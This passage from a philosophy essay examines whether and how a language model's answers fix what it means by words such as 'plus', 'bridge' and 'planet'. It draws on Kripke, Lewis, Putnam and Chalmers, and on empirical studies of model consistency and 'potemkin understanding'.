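Barman and colleagues say that the plus/quus problem predicts such a collapse. That seems mistaken, since the sceptic can raise the problem about somebody who never gets a sum wrong. Failure also doesn't show that the model means something other than plus. Most people would fail at 35-digit sums in their heads, and we don't conclude that they mean something odd by "plus". The results do show that the profiles of these models don't match addition exactly. Anyone who reads meaning directly off such a profile has to say that "plus"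 means some very complicated function for the model, unless they have grounds for calling some of the answers mistakes.

Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right, but it wrote out the steps correctly for only 24 of them. The other 66 correct answers are no evidence that the model used the rule in its prompt, although a written record may not reflect how a network actually adds.

The normativity complaint doesn't depend on how long the list is. If the list gives "28" for "19 + 19", adding another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries won't make 38 the answer the model should have given.

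### Idealising away the errors

Kripke considered the natural response, which is to count only what a speaker would say under good conditions, and thought that both ways of describing those conditions fail. We can describe them physically, by giving the speaker extra brain matter and centuries of good health, but then we don't know what she would say. Or we can suppose that she has whatever she needs to carry out her intentions about "plus". She would then give the sum if she intends to add, but the sceptic was asking whether she intends to add or to quadd.

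Simon Blackburn defends the physical version. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there, so Jones may be disposed to add numbers that she will never reach. Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri with its structure unchanged, while Jones would need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show that she has the capacity to be world champion.

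A model is more like the glass here. Engineers can often run a network on inputs longer than its normal limit without changing its weights, so there is a definite answer to what it would say. But if it already gets long sums wrong within that limit, there is little reason to expect correct sums beyond it. Extending the model's capacity would then replace the objection that its responses cover only finitely many cases with the objection that some of them are wrong.

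Jared Warren tries to deal with error by considering only normal situations. On his proposal, Jones means plus if she almost always gives the sum when she is clear-headed, and if the proportion of other answers tends towards zero as she does more sums. We can specify what counts as clear-headed (being sober, rested and so on) without mentioning what she means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Jones could satisfy Warren's condition either by meaning plus and answering correctly, or by meaning some function like quus and answering incorrectly with a clear head. Warren can reply that the second case is impossible on his view, because to have the disposition *is* to mean plus. Smith is a harder case for him, because if Smith still never carries when he is sober and well rested, Warren's proposal cannot count 28 as a mistake. Language models don't get drunk or tired, and the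 ones that Barman and colleagues tested got clearly worded sums wrong even when given the rule.

Chalmers's ideal reflection would correct Smith, but like Kripke's second option it takes what Smith means by "plus" as given, so it can't answer the sceptic. The distinction between competence and performance that Millière and Buckner apply to models has a similar limit. It lets us say that a model can add but made a mistake in a long sum, but only after we have decided that the model was adding.

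### Lewis on natural properties

David Lewis proposed a different kind of answer in 1983. He argued that if Jones adds large numbers, she carries on as she did with small ones, whereas quadding them would be a change. Nothing in Jones constitutes an intention to change what she does at 57, so she intends to add. If the sceptic asks why adding counts as "the same", Lewis replies that some properties and functions are objectively more *natural* than others, and that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition has one clause for small numbers and another for large ones. On his view, an interpretation of a speaker has to fit how she uses her words, and where several fit equally well, the best is the one that assigns the most natural meanings.

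Lewis's principle also covers ordinary words. A thing is *grue* if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Everything we have called "green" so far fits "grue" as well, but green is more natural, so our word means green rather than grue.

Appealing to naturalness is a good reply to the objection that a model's responses cover only finitely many sums. A function that matches addition for every sum that fits in a prompt and gives 5 for the rest is less natural than addition, so a model that correctly answers every sum that fits in a prompt means plus. Naturalness may also help with errors, if we let it outweigh some misfit with the model's answers. A function that agreed with all of a model's wrong answers to 35-digit sums might take an enormous table to state, so it seems better to say that the model means plus and often gets long sums wrong.

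But the function that adds the columns and ignores the carry is at least as simple as addition, and it fits Smith's answers perfectly. On Lewis's principle, he would seem to mean that function. We could avoid this result by pointing out that Smith would accept 38 if we counted out the marbles in front of him. But we would then be treating some of his dispositions as corrections of others, and the sceptic will ask what justifies that.

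Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright object to appeals to simplicity because Jones knows straight away that she means plus, without working out which hypothesis about her past use is simplest. Their objection also affects Lewis's proposal, but it matters much less for a language model, since we needn't assume that a model has special knowledge of what its own words mean. Lewis's proposal may therefore work better for models than for people, though critics would add that naturalness doesn't explain why either should use a word one way rather than another.

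### Looking inside the machine

Lewis also let the interpreter use all the physical facts about a person, not just their behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares him with Donald Davidson, who asked how we could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone.

A network that computes quus rather than plus must somehow treat numbers from 57 upwards differently. If we understood the network well enough to see that nothing in it responds to that boundary, we could rule out the original quus even if we had never tested a number above 56.

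Kripke answers that real machines break down. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reports a 1984 lecture in which Kripke developed the point. A machine with fixed storage can't give the product of every pair of numbers, so no actual machine strictly computes multiplication. Burgess defines *nultiplication* as a function that gives the product for numbers below N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. We want to say that a pocket calculator multiplies, and that it would give the right product for larger numbers too if nothing went wrong. But whether something has gone wrong depends on which program we take the machine to be running, because the same physical event might be a breakdown in a machine that multiplies and correct operation in one that does something else.

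The difficulty arises even when no part of a machine is broken. Suppose a circuit adds numbers using eight binary digits, which allow totals up to 255. If we enter 200 and 100, it displays 44, which is 300 minus 256. We can describe the circuit as an adder that fails on large totals, or as a perfect device for a kind of addition that starts again from 0 after 255, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Both descriptions fit the same wiring. If the circuit came from a shop, we could find out what the manufacturer intended, but if it had fallen from the sky, as Kripke puts it, we couldn't.

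A language model's developers didn't design the part that adds, which formed during training. They presumably wanted correct sums, and by that standard the answer 28 is wrong. But the standard comes from what the developers wanted rather than from the model's responses or weights.

Other philosophers think Kripke asks for too much. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function, and claims that this account avoids his criticisms without circularity. Even if it does, it tells us only which function a system computes, and we would still have to explain why the system's word "plus" stands for that function. An investigator might find an internal state that is active whenever the model adds. But Boghossian argues that Kripke's questions apply to symbols inside a thinker as much as to spoken words, so the investigator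 would still have to explain what makes that state stand for plus.

The network's internal structure can still help by excluding functions that would need mechanisms the network lacks. This leaves mainly functions that differ from addition on inputs where the network fails or that it can't process.

On the solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein, other people may say that Jones means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when she goes wrong. This doesn't require finding a fact about Jones that settles what she means. Barman and colleagues think the solution works less well for models than for people, because a model under test faces only a fixed set of recorded answers. That is true of a benchmark, but users and developers regularly correct models. Still, on Kripke's solution, a profile shows what a model means only by comparison with how people use the word.

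### Exchanging the referents

Quine and Putnam's argument applies even to a speaker who makes no mistakes and has unlimited capacity. For example, a language might have three names and two predicates for talking about the Sun, the Earth and the Moon. One predicate, "orbits", relates each body only to the one it most directly goes round. We can reinterpret the language by shifting every referent from the Sun to the Earth, from the Earth to the Moon, or from the Moon to the Sun.

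| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the Sun" | the Sun | the Earth |
| "the Earth" | the Earth | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | the Sun |
| "shines by its own light" | true of the Sun | true of the Earth |
| "orbits" | Earth to Sun, Moon to Earth | Moon to Earth, Sun to Moon |

"The Earth orbits the Sun" is true on both the usual and the shifted interpretation. On the shifted one, it means that the Moon bears the new relation to the Earth, which is true because the pair "Moon to Earth" is in the last column. "The Sun orbits the Earth" is false on both. "Something orbits everything that shines by its own light" is true on both, since on the shifted interpretation only the Earth "shines", and the Moon "orbits" it.

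This works for every sentence of the language. If π is the shift, a name that referred to an object o now refers to π(o), and a predicate that was true of the objects in a class F is now true of the objects to which π takes the members of F. So π(o) is in the new class exactly when o was in F. Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, counting the one that leaves everything in place, so six interpretations agree about the truth of every sentence. With ten objects, there would be 3,628,800 such interpretations.

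*Structure and Categoricity* (2015) explains that Putnam used rearrangements of this kind to raise doubts about whether anything fixes what our words refer to. We can also choose a rearrangement of the things in each imagined world and adjust the names and predicates to match. Every sentence then keeps its truth-value in every world, but the intensions of the names change. Even a profile with the right verdict on every sentence in every possible case would therefore still leave open which objects the names pick out.

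One reply is that "the Moon" refers to the Moon because the Moon helps cause our use of the name. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "Names refer to what causes their use" to everything else we accept, he can reinterpret "causes" along with the other words so that the sentence is true on the shifted interpretation too. But the reply was that causation itself connects the name to the Moon, which could be true however anyone interprets a *sentence* about causation. So Putnam's answer seems to miss the point. Lewis can add that the shifted "orbits" is an unnatural relation, since gravity doesn't hold the Sun in a path around the Moon.

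Causes and natural properties may thus settle what the names refer to, but neither is part of a profile of verdicts on sentences.

### Text, pictures and things

Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the worry that language models have access only to linguistic form, which underdetermines reference. The shifted interpretation makes this worry precise. A model trained only on text might learn which sentences about the solar system are true, but every interpretation in the example makes the same sentences true. Mandelkern and Linzen would reply that the words in the text already refer to things and that the model inherits their reference. That reply works if something fixed what those words referred to when people wrote them. If nothing did, the reference of the model's words is no less determinate than that of human words.

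Carnap's linguist tests how far a specimen can vary in size, shape or colour before a word no longer applies to it. An investigator can describe a small blue horse to a text-only model, but every word of her description is open to reinterpretation too.

With a model that takes images, she can come much closer. She can show it a photograph of a horse, shrink the animal, turn it blue, add a horn, and ask each time whether it is a horse. A photograph of the Moon is also causally linked to the Moon, because light from the Moon helped produce it. If a model calls something "the Moon" when shown such photographs but not when shown photographs of the Sun, we have a reason to reject the shifted interpretation, and we could not have got that reason from more text.

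But Karl had learned his words among real animals before the linguist showed him any pictures. A model trained only on text and images has never encountered a real horse. When it answers yes to "Is this a horse?", it may be applying the word to the animal in the photograph, or it may use "horse" for pictures with a certain look. The investigator could ask whether someone could ride the thing it calls a horse, but the answer would be more text that she would have to interpret. A robot with a camera that had to find a horse and lead it somewhere would give her better evidence.

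Real objects don't remove every doubt either. In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean *rabbit*, but it might also mean *part of a rabbit that is still attached*. Both are in view whenever either is, so pointing again won't help. *Concept Alignment* (2024) raises this example for communication between people and AI models. It concludes that using the same language isn't enough for mutual understanding, and that we should try to give models our conceptual structure. That would probably help in practice, but two systems could agree completely in structure and still refer to different things, because the shifted interpretation of "Sun", "Earth" and "Moon" preserves all the structure of the original.

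Pictures also help only with words for things we can see. A photograph of a lake won't show whether the liquid is H2O or XYZ. Nor will a photograph of 68 marbles next to another 57 settle what a model means by "plus". If the model replies that there are 125 altogether, the sceptic can say that it made a mistake in quounting them.

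## What tests of language models' use of terms have found

No set of answers rules out every strange hypothesis about what a word means, but an experimenter rarely needs to rule them all out. She usually has two or three hypotheses that someone might hold, as Carnap's linguists did about "Pferd", and needs cases for which they predict different answers.

### Sampling a profile

One hypothesis is that a model applies the word "bridge" to structures built for crossing a gap. Another is that it applies the word to anything people use to cross one, however it got there. Both hypotheses predict that the model will call an ordinary road bridge a bridge, so the experimenter describes two cases where their predictions differ. The first is a tree that fell across a stream in a storm and that villagers now cross every day. The second is a stone structure built for crossing a river that changed course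 just after the structure was finished, so nobody has ever crossed it. The experimenter also includes a road bridge and a garden wall as checks, since a model that gets those wrong has probably misread the question.

She presents each case to the model 50 times and allows the answers "yes", "no" and "can't say". She starts a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. All the numbers in this example are invented.

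| Case | If "bridge" means *built for crossing* | If it means *used for crossing* | Yes | No | Can't say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road bridge | Yes | Yes | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallen tree | No | Yes | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| Stone structure nobody has crossed | Yes | No | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| Garden wall | No | No | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The model usually answers yes to both test cases, so neither hypothesis fits. Perhaps it applies "bridge" to anything that people built *or* use for crossing. A ferry would be a good test of this, because people build and use ferries to cross rivers, but hardly anyone would call a ferry a bridge.

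The model said yes to the fallen tree 70 per cent of the time. If p is the proportion of yes answers and n the number of samples, the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the result, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. The underlying probability could easily be anything from 57 to 83 per cent, which is two standard errors either way. Four times as many samples would halve the error. If the software reveals the probability of each possible next token, the experimenter may be able to read off the figure for "yes" without sampling at all. Setting the temperature to zero looks like another short cut, but it hides what she wants to measure. A model that leans towards yes at 70 per cent would then say yes nearly every time, and so would a model at 99 per cent.

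She also needs to keep "can't say" separate from "no", because the abstentions mark out Carnap's zone of vagueness. If she leaves the five abstentions out of the count, the share of yes answers rises to 78 per cent. If she doesn't offer "can't say" as an option, the model has to answer yes or no in those cases too, and she can't tell which answers would have been abstentions.

### When the wording changes the answer

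Collecting more samples reduces the effects of chance, but not the effects of wording. Suppose our experimenter describes the fallen tree in five different ways and collects 50 answers to each, and the model answers yes 70, 92, 40, 84 and 54 per cent of the time. The average is 68 per cent. If she treats all 250 answers as one sample, the standard error is about 3 points. But she could have used many other wordings, and the results for these five differ by far more than chance would explain. Calculated from the five percentages, the standard error is about 9.5 points. To reduce it, she needs more wordings, since repeating the same five will barely help.

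The rewordings must also be versions of the same question. A question phrased with "turns out" concerns a different intension from one phrased with "had been", so a model that answers them differently may still be consistent.

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, measured how much wording affected the answers of GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model. They had the model paraphrase their English questions and translate them into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, then compared its answers to the original and new versions. Because the model had produced each new version as an equivalent of the original, it was harder to object that the two meant different things to it.

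Ohmer and colleagues measured consistency as the proportion of questions that get the same answer in both versions, whether or not the answer is right. A model that names Marrakesh in English and "Marrakesch" in German when the correct city is Rabat counts as consistent. Differences in accuracy between the versions limit consistency. A model that gets 80 per cent right in one version and 60 per cent in the other can't give matching answers to more than 80 per cent of the questions. The researchers therefore compared each result with the highest score that the model's accuracy allowed, and with the score for asking the same English question twice.

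When asked who had won medals in Olympic downhill skiing, GPT-3.5 gave matching answers 88.9 per cent of the time to repeated questions but only 61.5 per cent of the time to paraphrases. It got at most 38 per cent of these questions right, so it was often guessing, though not at random, since random guesses would have matched much less often when a question was repeated. Often it favoured one wrong answer for one wording and a different answer for another. Philosophers often choose cases on which a speaker has no settled verdict, and there too a small change of wording may be enough to change the answer.

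In a test closer to the use of terms, GPT-3.5 had to label one sentence as an "entailment" or a "contradiction" of another, or as "neutral". Its English and German answers matched only 51.2 per cent of the time. When it had to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects, they matched at least 84 per cent of the time. Ohmer and colleagues suspect that results on the first task depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and they report that GPT-4 did much better at it. The 51.2 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to current models, but it shows how much two samples of one model's profile can differ.

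Ohmer and colleagues took their idea from Frege, though they use "sense" loosely, since a good translation would normally keep the sense of the original. Frege's stargazer can reasonably give different answers about Hesperus and Phosphorus because she doesn't know that they are the same planet. Someone who translates a question herself and then answers the two versions differently has much less excuse, but her mistake needn't be about meaning. GPT-3.5 was far better at adding numbers written out as words in English than in the other languages, and we wouldn't conclude that it meant something other than *plus* by the Swedish word.

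### Giving the model a definition

In these tests the model had to rely on what it had picked up in training. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, instead gave GPT-4 a definition to apply. Conceptual engineers are philosophers who propose better concepts and try to get people to use them, and Allen wanted to help them test their definitions on many cases at once.

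Allen used three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman", with one for each word from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. The others included two definitions of "planet" that astronomers considered at a 2006 meeting of the International Astronomical Union, and one of "woman" by the philosopher Sally Haslanger, on which being a woman involves being socially subordinate because of bodily features that people associate with a female role in reproduction. For each word, Allen drew 100 examples from Wikidata, a public database, which classed half of the first set as planets and half of the second as women. GPT-4 received the definition and a short Wikipedia description of the example, wrote an argument, and then answered "positive" or "negative".

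GPT-4's verdicts matched Wikidata's classification for 96 to 98 of the 100 examples, depending on the definition. There were 18 mismatches over the six tests. After reading the model's arguments, Allen blamed Wikidata for 12 of them and GPT-4 for the other six.

Allen compares this test with Carnap's robot, although the robot was never given a definition. Even if GPT-4 had followed its instructions perfectly, its answers would have shown only that it understood the definition it was given and could apply it, not what it means by "planet" without one.

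There is good reason to think GPT-4 didn't follow the definitions in its prompts perfectly. The definition of a planet that astronomers adopted on 24 August 2006 requires it to orbit the Sun, and only eight known planets do. Given this definition, GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 planets in Allen's sample. If those 49 were all different and all real, at least 41 of them didn't meet the definition. GPT-4 probably relied on the ordinary idea of a planet, which includes planets of other stars. Yet it rejected the remaining one, a brown dwarf that Wikidata lists as a planet, arguing in part that nothing in the description indicated that the object orbited the Sun.

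Haslanger's definition gives a similar result. A short biography rarely shows whether its subject is socially subordinate, and Allen had instructed the model to answer "negative" if it lacked the information to be sure. GPT-4 nevertheless accepted 48 of the 50 women. It rejected two, including Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria. Its stated reason for rejecting Klasnic was that the description didn't show that she met every condition. Allen counts this as the model's mistake, but "negative" looks like the right answer to the prompt, even though the model's argument contained a clear error. It took her high office as a sign that she met the condition about subordinate positions.

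High agreement with Wikidata is poor evidence that GPT-4 was using the definitions. Three quite different definitions of each word produced nearly the same verdicts, as we would expect if GPT-4 mostly ignored them and used the word as people usually do. Allen could have tested whether it was using the definitions with invented examples, such as a body that meets the definition of a planet but that nobody would ordinarily call one. All his examples came from a database of actual things, and the descriptions often revealed the ordinary classification.

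He does suggest how to include imagined worlds. The experimenter would add a description of a world *w* to the prompt, and the intension of the concept *c* would be the function that gives, for each *w*, everything to which the model says "positive". For any concept c, world w and thing e:

e is in the extension of c at w if and only if classify(c, e, w) = positive

This would turn the profile into an intension simply by declaring every answer correct. Allen builds on Jennifer Nado's work on classification procedures and cites her point that a procedure picks out a function of this kind only if it is consistent and thorough enough. GPT-3.5 would fail that condition because it gave different answers to the same question when the wording changed.

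None of this is a serious problem for Allen's purpose. He follows Nado in holding that conceptual engineers should care about how we classify things, whatever our words mean, and a procedure can be useful for that without revealing anyone's concept. He also supplies the definition in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, so the same limit applies to any conclusion about the model's own concepts.

### Defining a concept correctly and misapplying it

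A model may also supply the definition of a term itself. When people can define a term, we usually trust them to apply it correctly. Someone who says that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can probably tell whether a given poem is one.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few questions are usually enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Suppose, to simplify, that a student believes either that a haiku has the syllable pattern 5-7-5, 5-8-5 or 7-5-7, or that any three-line poem is a haiku. If she rejects a 5-8-5 poem and accepts a 5-7-5 poem, only the correct understanding fits her answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*.

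In their notation, an interpretation f assigns 1 or 0 to each possible definition or example, according to whether it is valid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a smallest set of items for which this holds:

If f is an interpretation that people have, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

The step from S to f\* depends on the first condition. A model might reject 5-7-5 poems that mention snow, which no student would do, and still get both of our questions right. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets every question in a keystone right but its interpretation isn't f\*. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. The problem of the billion possible profiles for "cat" arises here in practice, because exam questions written for people may not rule out interpretations that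 nobody had reason to consider.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases, such as *slant rhyme*, *Pareto optimality* and *sunk cost fallacy*. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write its own under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fall under the concept.

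GPT-4o, for instance, explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it didn't.

To check how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues had a model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. The table gives the results for four models. The researchers double the error rates in the first and last columns so that guessing scores 1, but here they are ordinary percentages.

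| Model | Examples classified wrongly | Wrong when writing examples | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with itself about its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 |

Across all the models tested, error rates were about 27.5 per cent for classifying and 40 per cent for each of the other two tasks. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the rates may be far lower now.

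The paper concludes that the models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o, which changed its verdict on about a third of its own examples. It fits DeepSeek-R1 much less well, since R1 almost always kept its verdict but still got many of the other tasks wrong. R1 may have a stable but unusual understanding of some concepts, or it may understand them well but have trouble producing what it intends, as a person can know exactly what a Shakespearean sonnet is and be unable to write one.

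In another test, the model graded its own answers. It answered a question from a standard benchmark, then wrote related questions and answered those. To catch a grader that approves everything, the researchers also had the model write and grade slightly wrong answers. On average, the grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time. For example, one model wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but then rejected that answer. Errors like this may come from losing track of a family tree and needn't reflect an odd concept of a cousin.

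The claim that no human would make such a combination of mistakes needs more support. Mancoridis and colleagues describe examples that anyone who understood the concept would get right, but they don't compare the models' error rates with those of people on the same tasks. Economics students, for example, often learn the definition of a Nash equilibrium before they can find one in a table of payoffs. The examples of psychological bias came from posts on an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable readers could disagree about some of them. The definition of potemkin understanding also has a problem, because a single wrong verdict makes f differ from f\*. By that standard, Smith, who adds without carrying, would fail too, and so would almost everyone else who ever makes a slip, unless we first idealise the slips away.

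The researchers also addressed the objection that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, even in a person. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly, its performance on ten further examples improved only modestly. This is stronger evidence than the gap between defining and applying a concept, because it shows that several correct classifications were a poor guide to the next ones. An experimenter who stops after a few good answers about "bridge" therefore risks misjudging how the model will apply the word to other cases.

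*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a more favourable result, using a test that goes from description to word instead of the reverse. The researchers gave models several descriptions paired with matching words, then a new description. They used the models' internal representations to predict people's judgements, and concluded that learning to predict text can produce concepts like ours. The two findings are compatible, because a model's network of concepts could resemble ours overall while the model still misapplies particular concepts in about a quarter of difficult cases.

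### Twin Earth, Gettier and Gödel

Published tests of language models on philosophers' own hypothetical cases are hard to find. A good one would be difficult to design, because the cases and the usual verdicts appear throughout the text that models learn from.

An experimenter can try to disguise a famous case by changing its details. Instead of Gödel and Schmidt, she could write about a small town where everybody knows Marta only as the woman who invented its walnut cake. Marta's assistant actually invented the cake, and Marta took the credit. When people in the town say "Marta", do they mean Marta or the assistant? If the model agrees with Kripke that "Gödel" refers to Gödel, but says that "Marta" refers to the assistant, it has probably memorised the famous verdict. If it gives Kripke's answer both times, it may be using names as Kripke says we do, or it may have learned the pattern of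 the puzzle and recognised it in a new setting. Philosophy students also learn to recognise the pattern, so it is not obvious that we should discount the model's answers for that reason.

The training text may also affect whose views a model's answers reflect. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes language models as primarily retrospective, because their outputs reflect the distribution of views in their training text. Nearly all the training text about XYZ comes from philosophers and their students. A model's firm "no" may therefore match philosophers' answers much better than it matches the divided verdicts that Tobia and colleagues found among ordinary people, so a less famous substance would be a fairer test.

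*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to any use of philosophers' thought experiments as benchmarks, because thought experiments serve mainly to draw out intuitions and persuade people to see things a certain way. The paper applies this point to Gettier cases as well as moral dilemmas. This is a good objection to marking a model right or wrong on whether the woman with the stopped clock knows the time. But Carnap's linguist wanted to know what Karl would say, not whether he was right, so a verdict that most philosophers reject would have been as informative as one they accept.

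We can compare a model's verdicts with people's without treating either as correct. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) did something like this for an earlier generation of models, using human data that Chaigneau and colleagues published in 2004. We could do the same with surveys about knowledge or names, if the model gets the same stories and answer choices as the people did.

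A match between a model's percentages and a survey's can still mislead. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a survey say that the woman knows the time, and a model gives the same answer in 60 per cent of samples. Most of the people may have been sure of their answers and disagreed with one another, without any one person being inclined to say yes six times out of ten. The model's answers all come from one set of weights, and whether they resemble those of one undecided person or many decided people depends on why they vary.

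### Vague, ambiguous or empty

The 70 per cent for the fallen tree has at least three possible explanations. "Bridge" may be vague for the model, with the tree as a borderline case. The model may use "bridge" for more than one concept and switch between them. Or the answers may not reflect any stable concept. The experimenter can't tell which from one percentage, but can vary the case and see how the answers change.

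If the word is vague, the share of yes answers should change gradually as she makes the tree more like an ordinary bridge or less like one. She might have the villagers flatten the top of the trunk, then add a handrail, then lay planks. The share should rise roughly step by step from 70% towards 100%, much as Karl becomes more inclined to say "blau" as the colour cards get bluer.

If the model has two concepts of a bridge, the right context should separate them. The share of answers that count the tree as a bridge might fall to 5 per cent when a paragraph about building regulations comes before the question, and rise to 95 per cent when the paragraph is about a hike through a forest. This would resemble the two sets of criteria that Tobia and colleagues found for "water". Averaging the two results to conclude that the model half counts the tree as a bridge would be a mistake.

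Under the third possibility, the answers would depend on things that have nothing to do with bridges. The percentages might change sharply when she changes the villagers' names or reverses the order of "yes" and "no", and follow no pattern when she adds the planks. GPT-4o's verdicts on its own examples look a little like this, but they varied in only about a third of cases, so something was keeping even those answers fairly steady.

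A model may show a mixture of all three, with different words in different conditions. Its use of "triangle" might be almost perfectly stable and its use of "slant rhyme" very unstable, so we shouldn't expect a single answer to whether language models have concepts in Carnap's sense. Instability on one case doesn't show that a word means nothing to the model. Karl hesitates over creatures halfway between a man and a dog, and he might well give a different answer on another day, but he still knows what "Mensch" means when he applies it to his neighbour.

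The experimenter has to include the relevant facts in her description, as with Karl and the fox, whichever explanation she favours. Otherwise, the model's beliefs about the tree may determine its answers, regardless of what it means by "bridge".

### Whose profile it is

A building regulator and a hiker might use "bridge" differently, and a model can play either of them. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which training on text gives a model a distribution of *personas*, or characters, and developers then train it further to select and refine one of them, the helpful assistant. Instructions can bring out other personas. If an experimenter begins her prompt with "You are a civil engineer", the answers may reflect how the engineer uses "bridge" instead of how the assistant does.

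In the Simons Foundation's abstract of *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes what we talk to as a *quasi-agent* with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. He uses the prefix to leave open whether the belief is real. He argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware that runs it.

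If that is right, our experimenter questioned 50 quasi-agents once each about the fallen tree, rather than one speaker 50 times, because she started 50 conversations. The quasi-agents all started from the same weights and prompt, so her result is more like a survey of identical twins than an interview with Karl. She can get closer to an interview by having the software generate the next answer 50 times from the same point in one conversation, without letting any answer affect the others. The result describes what that one quasi-agent was disposed to say at that moment, which is what Carnap's definition requires, since he made intensions relative to a speaker and a time. Asking the question 50 times in a row within the conversation would be worse, because the earlier answers would be part of the model's input and it might repeat them to stay consistent.

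What a user says can also change how a model uses a word within a conversation. If the user says at the start that fallen trees count as bridges, the model may call a fallen tree a bridge for the rest of the conversation. The user's next conversation would normally begin without that agreement. On Chalmers's view, the two conversations involve different quasi-agents with the same weights, and the word has a different profile for each.

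*Where is the Mind?* (2026) also treats one running conversation, whichever hardware carries it out, as the best of the candidates that philosophers had already proposed. Its argument concerns how the network works, particularly the links that attention maintains between earlier and later tokens. But it adds two candidates that give more weight to personas, the *instance-persona* and the *model-persona*, and argues that neither is easy to dismiss. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and leaves out the experience of talking to one. The experience may matter for other purposes, but an experimenter needs the mechanics to decide which answers to put in the same sample.

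Profiles can't settle every part of this dispute. Two machines that run the same weights on the same prompts have the same profile, apart from small rounding differences, so questioning them can't show that one machine rather than the other is the speaker. A profile also doesn't require a speaker that lasts, because the weights will assign the same probabilities to the same prompts whether or not one does. Jonathan Birch denies that language models are persisting interlocutors, and *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* challenges him.

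The profile of a model's weights covers every persona and every conversation, because each prompt includes the model's instructions and everything said so far. It is the most complete profile available, but it is unlikely to contain a single concept of a bridge. Suppose the model always says no to the fallen tree when playing an engineer and always says yes when playing a hiker. An experimenter who samples both personas equally will get yes 50 per cent of the time, which describes neither persona and not necessarily the assistant either. To find out what a chatbot means when it talks to its users, she would do better to test the assistant under the instructions it is given for those conversations, and to publish the instructions with her results.

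## Whether a profile explains what a model does

Suppose an experimenter has finished testing an assistant on the word "dog". She describes one more animal that barks and is on a lead, and the assistant calls it a dog. If someone asks why, and she answers that the assistant is disposed to call such animals dogs, she has said only that the assistant responded as it was disposed to respond.

Gilbert Ryle, who analysed much of the mind in terms of dispositions, accepted this consequence. According to Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ryle held that brittleness is not a cause of breaking, and that to call a glass brittle is just to say that it breaks easily. The blow breaks the glass because of how the atoms in the glass hold together. For a model, the prompt corresponds to the blow, and the network's processing of the prompt, which a profile does not describe, corresponds to how the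 atoms hold together.

Citing the whole profile doesn't explain the model's answer about the animal on the lead. The profile is a list of cases with the model's answer to each, and this case is on the list, so the explanation would include the very answer it is meant to explain. If we remove this case first, the remaining entries don't imply an answer to it, because they are compatible with both "yes" and "no".

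### Patterns in the answers

*Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett would reply that the list has a pattern. One sentence, "The assistant uses 'dog' for domestic dogs and believes what users tell it about the animals", covers thousands of entries and predicts answers to questions that nobody has asked. Dennett called this method the *intentional stance*. We predict what a system will do by asking what would make sense for it, given certain beliefs and desires. We do this with other people all the time without knowing anything about their neurons. The method would fail if the assistant called every third dog a cat, because no short description of its beliefs and concepts would fit its answers.

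The pattern explains more than the list does. Ball suggests that one thing explains another only if the second would not have happened without the first, and the list trivially passes this test. But he also expects a good explanation to carry over to similar cases, as the one-line description does. The description implies, for example, that the assistant would have said no to a fox on a lead.

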